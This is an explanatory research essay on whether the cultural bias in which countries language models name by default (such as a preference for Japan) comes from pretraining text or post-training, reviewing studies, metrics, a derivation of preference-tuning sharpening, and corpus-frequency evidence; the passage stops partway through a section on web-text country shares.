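# Does pretraining or post-training cause cultural bias in the places language models refer to, and how can the two be told apart?

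## What is a culturally biased reference, and where in training could it come from?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When people ask them about food, family, law or history, they often don't say which country they mean. The model then has to supply one, and the countries it supplies are few and fairly predictable. Some researchers attribute this pattern to the web text a model first learns from, and others to the later training that turns it into an assistant.

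In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave chat models prompts from their CROQ dataset, such as "What values shape family life in region/place? Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The prompt has "region/place" where a country would normally be named. It doesn't favour any country, but the model has to choose a place to answer.

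A *country reference* is a country that a model names or clearly implies in an answer when the prompt named none. An answer about households in Osaka refers to Japan even if it never uses the word "Japan". An *own-country reference* is a reference to a country where the language of the prompt is official. The term is broad, since Mexico, Spain and Peru all qualify for a Spanish prompt, and the United States, the United Kingdom and India for an English one. A *default* is the place a model assumes when the prompt doesn't specify one. It takes many answers to show a default, since a single answer shows only what the model referred to that time.

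Instructing a model to choose a place might create a default it would not otherwise have. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) offers related evidence from questions about institutions. When the instructions forced a single answer, models hedged less and committed more often to one country's framework, but the link between language and country did not change. Prompts in Chinese reliably brought out Chinese institutions under every instruction tried.

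### Knowledge, defaults and values

The phrase "cultural bias" covers at least three things. One is knowledge, such as whether the model can give Spain's emergency number when someone asks about Spain. Another is the default, such as which country's number the model gives when someone asks for the emergency number in Spanish without naming a country. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) reports a model that answered 911, which is right for Mexico and the United States but wrong for Spain, where the number is 112. The paper calls knowledge a capability and the default a propensity. A model can know a fact and not use it, which affects the person asking in much the same way as if the model didn't know it.

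A model's values are also distinct from the places it refers to. Researchers usually measure values by comparing the model's survey answers with those of people in various countries. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) did this with no country mentioned in the instructions. On its distance scale, GPT-5 was 87 points from the United States and 255 from Japan, and DeepSeek-V3.1 was 52 from the United States and 252 from Japan. Yet a later release, DeepSeek-V3.2, named Japan about twice as often as the United States on the CROQ questions when Fernandez de Landa and colleagues excluded own-country references. So a model can place its examples in Japan while its survey answers are close to those of Americans.

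The question of where country references come from is about a model's defaults. Studies of knowledge and values are useful for comparison, but a result about values does not necessarily apply to places.

### Counting references

The simplest measure is the share of references that go to a given country, such as Japan, but the result depends on the denominator. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues divide own-country references by the number of prompts, answered or not. For eight chat models taken together, that gives 51% in Hausa and 78% in Basque. Over half of this gap comes from a difference in *answer rate*, the share of prompts with an answer that can be scored, rather than from the places the models named. The models gave no usable place for 3,270 of the 10,560 Hausa prompts, compared with 903 in Basque. Excluding those prompts raises the figures to roughly 74% and 86%.

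Another measure, which they call diversity, is the number of distinct countries or regions a model names at least once. It takes no account of how often. For that they use *normalised entropy*, which they describe as the evenness of mentions across the places referenced. The standard formula that fits this description is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

where K is the number of countries named and pᵢ is the share of references that go to country i. The result is 1 when every named country gets the same share and approaches 0 as one country takes nearly everything.

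Suppose a model produces 40 references: 20 to Japan, 10 to the United States, 5 to India and 5 to France. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the top of the fraction is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 and the bottom is log₂ 4 = 2, so normalised entropy is 1.75/2 = 0.875. Ten references to each country would give 1.

Suppose a second model also produces 40 references, with 20 to Japan, 12 to the United States and one each to eight other countries. Its references cover ten countries, compared with four for the first model, but its normalised entropy is lower, at about 0.63. Diversity and evenness can therefore move in opposite directions. The comparison is also affected by K, which differs between the two models. Dividing both entropies by the logarithm of 195, the number of countries in a fixed list, gives 0.23 for the first model and 0.27 for the second, which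 makes the second more even. Comparisons of normalised entropy between models that name very different numbers of countries depend a good deal on the choice of divisor, so it is safer to read them next to the raw shares.

### Biased compared with what?

Researchers do not agree on how many references Japan ought to get, and these numbers don't determine it. The standard could be an equal share for every country or a share in proportion to population. *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation* (Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) instead used the number of English speakers in each of 127 countries, because the models it studied had learned from English text. The size of the measured bias depends on the standard. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", which is a ninefold tilt towards Canada against equal shares. But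 Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers as Canada, so against speaker numbers the tilt is about thirty-five-fold.

The choice of baseline can even reverse which countries seem to be favoured. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared countries that share a language, starting from roughly equal expected shares, and found that models refer to populous countries more than expected and small ones less. This advantage grows with the logarithm of population, so a country with ten times as many people scores only 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 is neutral. Because that growth is much slower than proportional, someone who thinks references should follow population could conclude from the same results that small countries get too many.

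A last option is the user's own country. *Dataset Geography* (2021), which maps the places mentioned in collections of text, treats it as a merit when a high percentage of entities come from countries where the language is spoken. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues list the corresponding figure for chat models as a bias. Both positions are reasonable. A person who writes in Japanese probably wants an answer about Japan, but French is official in 29 countries, so a prompt in French is weak evidence of which one the writer lives in.

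### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in several stages, each with its own data. Few publish these data, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

*Pretraining* comes first and uses more than 90% of the computing. It adjusts the model's parameters to predict each next token (a word or part of one) in a body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from the public archive Common Crawl made up 76% of the mix, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together 0.04%. The web pages were not written for language models, and the account of how they were selected mentions no quota for any country. Software dropped web documents without English text and removed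 spam and duplicates, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the best-scoring pages could enter the mix up to seven times.

That classifier's examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with ChatGPT. A page was therefore more likely to get into Olmo 3's pretraining data if it resembled a chatbot conversation. Any preferences chatbots have for particular countries could enter the model this way before post-training begins, though nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

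Next comes a shorter phase that developers call *mid-training*. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that the word has no agreed definition and reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the first and more than the second. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the last part of pretraining, when specialised data are added. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. Ordinary web pages made up about 28% of them, a smaller share than in pretraining. Other models had written or rewritten much of the rest, including mathematics, Python programs, and quiz questions that GPT-4o-mini made from Reddit threads. Instructions with answers, the kind of data that defines the next stage, made up 6%.

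Everything after this is *post-training*. It begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate answers to example prompts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million examples, about 302,000 of them from WildChat. Users typed the WildChat prompts. The answers in SFT datasets may come from paid writers, volunteers or another model. The next stage is *preference tuning*, with 150,000 pairs of answers, one in each pair marked as better. A training method called DPO makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. People can choose the better answer, but in many datasets a model does. The last stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes those that score well more likely. A program can score answers in mathematics or code. Olmo 3's training also applies the method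 to general chat, where no program can check an answer in that way.

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to tag one example dataset from each training stage for cultural content. It found such content in 65% of pretraining documents, 12% of SFT prompts, 18% of preference-tuning prompts and under 1% of prompts for training in reasoning. The drop after pretraining is large, but the figures are rough. The pretraining sample spans 80 languages, with 100,000 documents in English and 10,000 in each of the others, so most of it is not in English and it poorly represents an English corpus like Olmo 3's. For the later stages, the model tagged only the prompts and not the answers, which is where a country reference would appear. Human annotators also often disagreed about what counts as cultural. A low percentage can still be a lot of text, since 12% of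 the SFT sample is about 180,000 prompts.

### Base models and chat models

A *base model* is what developers release after pretraining, including mid-training. A *chat model* is the same model after post-training. The base model continues text. Given the question about family life, it may answer, or it may just as easily write five more questions, since questions on the web often appear in lists. Post-training teaches the model to treat text between certain markers as a request and to reply.

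For this reason, researchers who want country references from a base model either measure the probabilities it gives to the next words, as Schwöbel and colleagues did with "I live in", or first show it a few example questions with answers. The distinction between the two kinds of model has also become less clear. Olmo 3's base version was trained on millions of instructions with answers during mid-training, with blank lines in place of the markers. If its references already lean towards Japan, that could come from this data rather than from web pages.

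### The causal question

The origin of a chatbot's defaults matters to anyone who wants to change them, because a fault in the post-training data takes much less training time to repair. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, pretraining and mid-training took about 47 days and post-training took about nine. The origin hardly matters to someone who only uses the chatbot, and *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* takes that view for deployed systems.

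R(P, T) is the distribution of references from a model with pretraining data P and post-training data T. The effect of the post-training data is the difference between R(P, T) and R(P, T′), where T′ is another post-training set and everything else stays the same, including the pretraining data, model size, training method and prompts. Similarly, the effect of the pretraining data is the difference between R(P, T) and R(P′, T), where P′ is another pretraining set. Neither definition depends on what a fair share of references would be. Both require specifying the alternative data, because "different data" could mean the same examples with the Japanese ones removed, or another company's entire dataset.

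Almost no published comparisons have this form. Comparing a base model with its chat version sets R(P, T) against a model with no post-training. A difference between them shows that post-training had an effect, but not whether the examples in T contained a preference for Japan or learning to answer questions brought out a preference that came from P. A correlation between a country's mentions in the pretraining text and its probability in the model's output is even weaker evidence, and Schwöbel and colleagues say that the correlation they found does not establish the cause.

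The two effects also don't have to sum to the total bias. Suppose Japan gets 5% of references when the data at both stages are neutral, 5% when only one stage uses its real data, and 25% when both do. Replacing the real data at either stage with neutral data would remove the whole 20-point excess. Each stage is then fully responsible, in the sense just defined, and the question of what percentage of the bias is due to pretraining has no answer. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when two causes are present together.

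## What are the competing explanations, and what does each predict?

There are five main explanations for why chat models name so few countries. Models may learn to favor those countries from their pretraining text. Post-training data, or the people and programs that rate answers, may introduce the preference. Post-training may strengthen a weak preference in the base model, or it may only reveal one that was already at full strength. Or the spelling of a name and the way software splits it into tokens may matter more than how many documents mention it. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they make different predictions, and blaming "the data" or "alignment" doesn't distinguish between them.

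### Inheritance from pretraining text

The oldest explanation is that a model repeats the proportions of the text it learned from. If web pages about family life mention Japan more often than Peru, the model will too. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), a report on OpenAI's GPT-2, suggested using such models to study how patterns in training data lead to biased outputs. It also attributed bias to researchers' choices, but its examples were choices about text: the model's main language and the selection of its training data. GPT-2 was released as a base model, without post-training, so post-training could not have caused its biases.

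Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, describe how it became the general assumption that bias comes from pretraining text. In their account, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed in 2017 that models learn gender and racial associations from statistical regularities in text. Bender and colleagues extended the point to large language models in 2021, and in 2023 Feng and colleagues traced models' political leanings to the political content of their pretraining text. If this is all right, making a model less biased requires changing its pretraining text.

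Work on culture also supports this view. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) found that OLMo-7B, an early open model from the Allen Institute, produced more memorised foods and clothes for cultures that its pretraining text mentions often. However, the prompts named the culture, so the result is mainly about the model's knowledge of each culture, not about which cultures it refers to by default when a prompt names none.

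The simplest inheritance explanation, that the bias comes from pretraining, predicts that a model will refer to roughly the same places before and after post-training. A large difference between a base model and its chat version is evidence against this explanation, but not against every explanation in which pretraining matters.

### Preferences that post-training adds

Doubts about the older assumption go back at least to *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which gave language models problems adapted from experiments on human reasoning. In one problem, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In another version, the chances are 80% and 100%. People tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain, although the gamble is worth more on average. Psychologists call this the certainty effect. The paper measures how much more often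 a model takes the $3,000 when it is certain. The increase was 0.00 for the original GPT-3, 0.24 for a version with instruction tuning, and 0.67 for a version also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference tuning. The paper concludes that tuning either introduces such biases or amplifies existing ones, but doesn't determine which.

Two papers from 2026 reject pretraining text as the main source of bias. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compare base and chat models and conclude that the bias in country references comes primarily from supervised fine-tuning data. Bladon and Bent similarly attribute a different bias, which side a model takes in disputes between countries, mainly to post-training. Both conclusions rest on evidence that the bias is weak before a training stage and strong after it. However, this pattern could occur even if the examples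 used at that stage did not contain the preference, and Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest inspecting the tuning instructions as a next step.

Language models asked for a story often include a lighthouse and a character called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. If Japan's prominence has the same kind of origin, the SFT data should contain a set of answers that place their examples in Kyoto or Osaka, and a model trained without those answers should refer to Japan less often.

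Raters could also create a preference. If they score an answer about Japan above an equally good answer about Ghana, preference tuning will move the model towards Japan even if no SFT example mentions Japan. A preference can also come from what the data leave out. Sahu and colleagues warn that the later stages, with their emphasis on mathematics, code and science, risk catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning while it trains on something else. Smaller countries could then disappear from the answers even if no example favours Japan.

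Some researchers blame both pretraining and post-training. Kan, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* that Western models put more weight on autonomy and Chinese models on harmony, which they attribute to "cultural imprinting" in pretraining followed by human feedback. That is plausible, but comparing Western with Chinese models can't separate the two stages, because their developers use different pretraining text as well as different post-training data and raters.

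### How preference tuning can sharpen a preference

Because of what it maximises, preference tuning can also greatly change which places a model refers to, even if no rater has a view about Japan.

Let π₀(y | x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the same probability for the tuned model. Let r(x, y) be the reward, a number that stands for how much raters like the answer. Training by reward alone could push the model into strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The tuned model should make the average of

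r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as large as possible, where the average is over its own answers and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

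Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. We can check the solution by substituting it into the quantity above, which then becomes β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term doesn't depend on π, so the best the training can do is make the divergence zero, which happens when π equals π*.

An answer's tuned probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Two answers with the same reward keep their relative odds. If one answer's reward is higher by d, tuning multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(d/β). With β at 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.14 multiplies the odds by about four.

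Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add an assumption about raters. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and psychologists have found several versions of this tendency, including the mere-exposure effect (we like what we have met before). The paper calls the corresponding habit in raters *typicality bias*. As a measure of familiarity it uses the log-probability of an answer under the base model, which has learned from a huge amount of ordinary text. The reward is then

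r(x, y) = u(x, y) + α log π₀(y | x)

where u is how useful the answer really is and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. (The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out.) Since exp((α/β) log π₀) is just π₀ raised to the power α/β, substituting this reward into the solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ · exp(u(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If raters favour familiar text at all, α is positive and γ is above 1. When several answers are equally useful, the factor containing u is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on their original probabilities raised to the power γ. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely when γ is 2, and 32 times as likely when γ is 5. This is *sharpening*, training that makes a model's likely answers more likely and its unlikely answers rarer without adding a new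 preference. Questions that let the model choose the place fit the condition of equal usefulness well, because a good answer about Peru is as useful as one about Japan.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

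That is decent evidence that raters favour probable text, but I would not put these numbers into the formula for γ.

The estimate uses the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that improbable text is often defective, so some raters may simply have marked down clumsy writing. The test also covers answers in general, so it doesn't show that raters find an answer about Japan more familiar than one about Peru.

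Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. *OffsetBias* (2024) lists a "familiar knowledge bias" among the faults of such judges, which favour idioms and well-known facts over answers that follow the instruction more exactly. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how much the model favours predictable writing when judging.

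A bigger difficulty for sharpening is that its formula describes preference tuning, while Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that country references change most during SFT. SFT has no reward or raters, and it moves the model towards its examples, whatever they are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the dataset. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

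These results may be compatible, because SFT answers often come from another chat model. If preference tuning had already sharpened that model's references toward a few countries, a new model trained on its answers would learn the same narrow selection. The new model's preference for those countries would then come from its post-training data, even though sharpening had produced it in the earlier model.

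### How sharpening can reverse a ranking

Sharpening can help a country that was behind in the total over many questions, even though on any single question it can help only the country that was already ahead.

Sharpening alone can change which country a model names most often. In a hypothetical example, a base model is given three prompts. On each of the first two, it names Japan with probability 0.30 and the United States with probability 0.25. On the third, it never names Japan and names the United States with probability 0.60. The remaining probability on each prompt is split among other countries, at 0.05 each. The United States leads on average, with 0.37 against 0.20 for Japan. But if sharpening makes the model always give its most probable answer, it names Japan on two prompts and the United States on one.

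Intermediate exponents show how much sharpening the reversal needs:

| Exponent γ | Japan, average share | United States, average share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Always the top answer | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Mild sharpening doesn't put Japan ahead here, because the United States gains on the third prompt as fast as Japan gains on the other two. Japan overtakes the United States only when the exponent passes 6. Real questions differ in roughly this way. The chat models that Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested named Japan most often on many topics, but named the United States most often on geography and the economy.

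Suppose instead that raters do favour Japan, and that tuning multiplies its odds by four on every prompt. Japan's average share becomes 0.42 and that of the United States 0.29, a lead of 13 points. Sharpening with an exponent of 10 gives a lead of 15 points, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the averages alone. The results differ clearly on the third prompt, where sharpening raises the United States from 0.60 to almost 1, while a reward for Japan leaves it at 0.60. Researchers therefore need the probabilities for each prompt, before and after tuning, to decide between these explanations.

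Even those data can mislead, because training acts on whole answers rather than on countries. Suppose Japan's 0.30 is split among six answers at 0.05 each, while the United States' 0.25 is a single answer. Squaring the probabilities gives Japan 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015 and the United States 0.0625, so the United States moves ahead on that question. Prompts that ask only for a country's name largely avoid this problem, because each country then has roughly one answer.

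The temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, has a similar effect. When the choice is a single token, a temperature of T raises the probabilities to the power 1/T, so a temperature of 0.5 squares them. A base model and a chat model can therefore differ in the places they refer to just because they run at different temperatures.

### A preference that the base model does not show

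A base model might also already have the full preference but not show it in the test. Under this explanation, called *latent preference*, post-training makes the model answer questions but, unlike sharpening, doesn't change how strongly it favours Japan when it answers.

Suppose that 5% of a base model's continuations of a prompt read like an assistant's reply, and that 30% of those refer to Japan. The other 95% read like forum posts, lists of questions or school essays, and 5% of those refer to Japan. Japan then appears in 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 6.25% of all continuations. If post-training makes every output an assistant's reply and changes nothing else, the figure rises almost fivefold to 30%, even though assistant-style replies refer to Japan no more often than before.

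Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) defend an account of this kind for cognitive biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They distinguish the latent bias a model acquires in pretraining from the observed bias in its outputs, which instruction data and chance can modify. All three also worked on the earlier *Instructed to Bias*, which found stronger biases after tuning. They now consider that result compatible with an origin in pretraining.

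They argue partly from how little data fine-tuning uses. They cite LIMA, a model that showed strong abilities after fine-tuning on only 1,000 well-chosen examples, which seems too few to have taught it much. But Hamilton and Mimno's dataset was also small, at 3,053 stories, and it apparently did teach a model something. So we can't tell from the size of a post-training dataset whether it revealed a preference or added one.

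Chat models' longer answers may also reveal preferences. Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness leads models to list several possible answers, and that the United States is often among the additional ones. A base model that gives only one answer has less opportunity to mention the United States.

This explanation is hard to refute because, however neutral a base model looks, someone can say that the test failed to bring out its preference. Bladon and Bent, who argue that post-training creates the bias they measured, concede that they can't rule this out. The claim becomes testable only if its supporters say which test should reveal the preference, such as showing the base model a few neutral questions with answers so that it replies in the same form as a chat model. If Japan's share then rises to the chat model's level, the preference was latent. If it stays low, the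 explanation becomes much less plausible.

### Names, scripts and tokens

The remaining explanation is that some names are harder for a model to process than others. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) gives the example of makloube, an Arab dish whose Arabic name also means "flipped". A model correctly picked out the dish in an English text, where the name has no other meaning, but failed on the Arabic version of the same text. It picked out "lasagna" correctly in both languages.

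Tokenisation can make this worse. A model's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gives a frequent word its own token, so the model receives the same token for the dish and the adjective. The same written word can also have different meanings in other languages that use the Arabic script. A count of the documents containing a word can therefore mislead. Naous and Xu found that models did worse in Arabic on some of the most frequent Arab names, because many occurrences were not names.

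English also has a few ambiguous country names, such as Turkey, Jordan and Georgia, while "Japan" nearly always means the country. That could give Japan a small advantage over those countries, but hardly over France or Peru, whose names are just as clear. Naous and Xu also tested whether models recognise names and which names they predict in a given sentence, not which country they name when the prompt leaves it open. Their explanation is more promising for differences between prompt languages than for the preference for Japan in English.

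### Comparing the predictions

Comparing a base model with its final chat version can provide evidence against simple inheritance, but it can't rule out installation, sharpening or a latent preference. Testing a copy of the model saved after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps separate these three. If the model's references have already changed by then, raters scoring that model's own answers can't have caused that change.

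Researchers can also use *cross-tuning*, which fine-tunes each of two base models separately on its own post-training data and on the other's. If the post-training data install the preference, the places a tuned model refers to should depend on which dataset it was tuned on. Under every other explanation, they should depend mostly on the base model, so cross-tuning tests installation well but can't tell the other explanations apart. If they depend partly on both, the two causes may be interacting.

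Itzhak and colleagues chose models whose biases clearly differed, because swapping two datasets with the same effect can't show where a bias comes from. This matters for references to Japan, which most chat models favour. If two post-training datasets both contain answers from models with that preference, swapping them will leave the references unchanged, and the base model will wrongly appear to be the source. The datasets therefore need to favour different countries.

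The predictions below are for each explanation acting alone.

| Explanation | Base model | SFT checkpoint | Final chat model | Base model tuned on another model's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance from pretraining text | Already favours the countries that its text mentions most | Close to the base model | Close to the base model | References follow the base model |
| Installation by post-training | No strong preference for the chat model's favourites | Moves towards the countries in the SFT answers; no shift yet if raters are the cause | Favours the countries in the post-training data or those that raters prefer | References follow the new data |
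| Sharpening | Weak preferences that differ from question to question | Little change, unless SFT also sharpens | Same top country on each question, with a larger share; totals may reverse | The base model's own favourites grow stronger |
| Latent preference | Looks neutral in a poor test; matches the chat model in a good one | The preference appears once the model answers questions | Close to the SFT checkpoint | References follow the base model, whatever the examples are about |
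| Language and tokenisation | Favours places with names that are easy to process; varies with the prompt's language | Same pattern as the base model | Same pattern as the base model | References follow the base model and its tokeniser |

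## Do the countries in pretraining text predict the countries models name?

The countries in pretraining text partly predict the countries models name. Web pages in a given language are often about the countries where people speak it, which is consistent with chat models referring to those countries when they answer in that language. Japan is an exception, because English web text has at least five times as many culturally relevant documents about the United States as about Japan, yet chat models name the two countries about equally often.

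### Tracing an answer to a corpus

To trace an output such as "kimono" to a training corpus, researchers need to count how many documents contain the word, how many contain it near "Japan" or "Japanese", and how often the model produces it when asked about Japanese clothing. If the model learned the association from text, it should produce the word more often when more documents contain it near the country's name. The total number of documents containing the word matters because a word like "shirt" is so common that it appears near the name of every country.

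This comparison is possible only when developers publish their training text, as the Allen Institute did for OLMo-7B. The model was trained on Dolma, an English-heavy collection of about three trillion tokens. Researchers can search a collection of that size with WIMBD ("What's in my big data?"), which retrieves the documents that contain given terms, and infini-gram, which counts how often a phrase of any length occurs.

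Li and colleagues used both. They had OLMo-7B complete sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then used Llama 3 70B to extract the foods and garments from the completions. Their method, MEMOED, classifies each item as memorised or not for each culture.

It begins with single documents. A document counts as evidence for a link between an item and a culture in either of two cases:

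- It names that culture at least as often as all other cultures combined, and the item appears within 2,048 tokens of the name, which is as much text as OLMo-7B can read at once.
- It names that culture at least half as often as the others combined, and the item appears within two sentences of the name.

The contribution score is the number of such documents divided by the total number of documents that contain the item. MEMOED classifies an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the mean for all cultures for which the model produced the item. For example, if the model produces a dish for ten cultures, with a score of 0.40 for one and 0.02 for each of the others, the mean is 0.058 and the standard deviation is 0.114. The first culture's score is 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the dish counts as memorised for that culture.

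If two of the ten cultures score 0.40, each is only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and the dish counts as memorised for neither. The method therefore picks out items that are distinctive of one culture and can miss a dish that two neighbours share. With six or seven cultures, no score can reach the threshold of 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. (For five or fewer, MEMOED uses a different rule and picks the top-scoring culture.) This doesn't seem to affect the main result much, because Li and colleagues got nearly the same correlations with a threshold of 2, which can be reached with six or seven cultures.

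### What frequency explains in OLMo-7B

By this test, OLMo-7B had memorised 46% of the 2,370 different foods and 26% of the 1,002 different garments it produced. When repeats are counted, memorised items made up only 4.1% of the food responses and 0.8% of the clothing responses.

Most responses were common items such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. The 98 foods and 110 garments that appeared for more than half of the cultures made up 79% of food responses and 91% of clothing responses. Almost all of these garments were at least 1,000 times as frequent in Dolma as the memorised garments. The more frequent a common item was relative to the memorised items, the more cultures the model produced it for.

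The model also tended to memorise more foods and garments from cultures that were mentioned in more documents. Across the 110 cultures, the number of documents that mention a culture had a rank correlation of 0.67 with its number of memorised foods and 0.54 with its memorised garments. (A rank correlation compares the order of two lists and is 1 when the order is the same.) Items from well-documented cultures also appeared in answers about other cultures. For example, the model described people from South Korea, Kenya and El Salvador as wearing kimonos.

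These results come from a base model, so post-training can't have caused them. But the prompts named the culture, so the results don't show which culture the model would choose. If the finding about very frequent items applied to countries, the most frequently mentioned country, which in English text is the United States and not Japan, would crowd out the others.

### When more mentions don't help

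Naous and Xu found an exception in Arabic to the simple frequency account, in which a model handles a name better the more often it appears in the training text. They extended the benchmark from *Having Beer after Prayer?* (2023), which had shown that models favoured Western names, foods and places in Arabic sentences where they didn't belong. The original was only in Arabic, so it couldn't show whether a model would do better on the same sentence in English. The new benchmark, CAMeL-2, has 58,086 Arab and Western entities and 367 contexts, all in both languages. The contexts come from posts on X, with a gap where the entity goes.

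In one test, researchers fill the gap with an entity and ask the model to extract it from the text. Llama 3.3 70B had these accuracies, in per cent:

| Entity type | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
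| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

For locations, the gap between Western and Arab entities is 14.9 points in Arabic and 1.3 in English. For food, however, the gap is slightly larger in English, and in Arabic the model does better on Arab drinks than on Western ones. A second test compares the probabilities a model gives to Arab and Western entities when filling in a blank. Here too, models adapted better to Arab contexts in English than in Arabic, except for food and drink.

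Naous and Xu then counted how often each entity appears in mC4, a public collection of web text, because the developers of these models don't publish their training data. Accuracy was highest for entities that appear between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. It was lower for very rare entities, as expected if models do better on entities they have seen more often, but it also fell for entities that appear more than a million times. This second drop was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

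The likely reason is double meanings like that of makloube. One Arabic place name is also the word for "proposed", and the Arabic spelling of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is also the Persian word for "weight". Even 70-billion-parameter models barely reached 70% accuracy on frequent Arab place names with a second meaning, while most models reached nearly 90% on names without one. Western place names rarely have a second meaning in Arabic because they are transliterations. So some of the apparent preference for the West comes from difficulty with ambiguous words.

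Tokenisation adds to the difficulty. Models did worst on names that their tokeniser keeps as a single token, especially when the token is also an ordinary word. The models with the largest Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, did worse on these names than models with medium-sized vocabularies.

The cause is still pretraining, because the second meanings are in the pretraining text and developers fix the tokeniser before pretraining starts. But it is wrong to assume that every occurrence of a word is a mention of the place. MEMOED's contribution score partly avoids this mistake, because a name that usually means something else gets a low score.

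Naous and Xu did not compare base models with their chat versions. They did find an even larger gap for locations, 27 points, in XLM-R, an older model that never had chat training. But they had to fine-tune XLM-R to pick out names, and they used different datasets for Arabic and English, which may account for some of the difference between the languages.

### Japan's share of English web text

For countries themselves, the most useful counts come from the pretraining sample that Sahu and colleagues tagged for cultural content. Its documents come from CulturaX, a cleaned collection of web pages, and also have a tag for the country they are about. These are the most common countries among the documents with both tags:

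| Language of the text | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | United States, 18.1% | India, 8.3% | United Kingdom, 4.5% |
| Spanish | Spain, 31.5% | Mexico, 13.5% | Argentina, 12.5% |
| Portuguese | Brazil, 74.1% | Portugal, 10.7% | United States, 1.3% |
| German | Germany, 63.3% | Austria, 8.8% | Switzerland, 5.8% |
| Arabic | Egypt, 18.7% | Saudi Arabia, 10.8% | Morocco, 5.7% |
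| Amharic | Ethiopia, 73.4% | Turkey, 2.9% | Eritrea, 2.4% |

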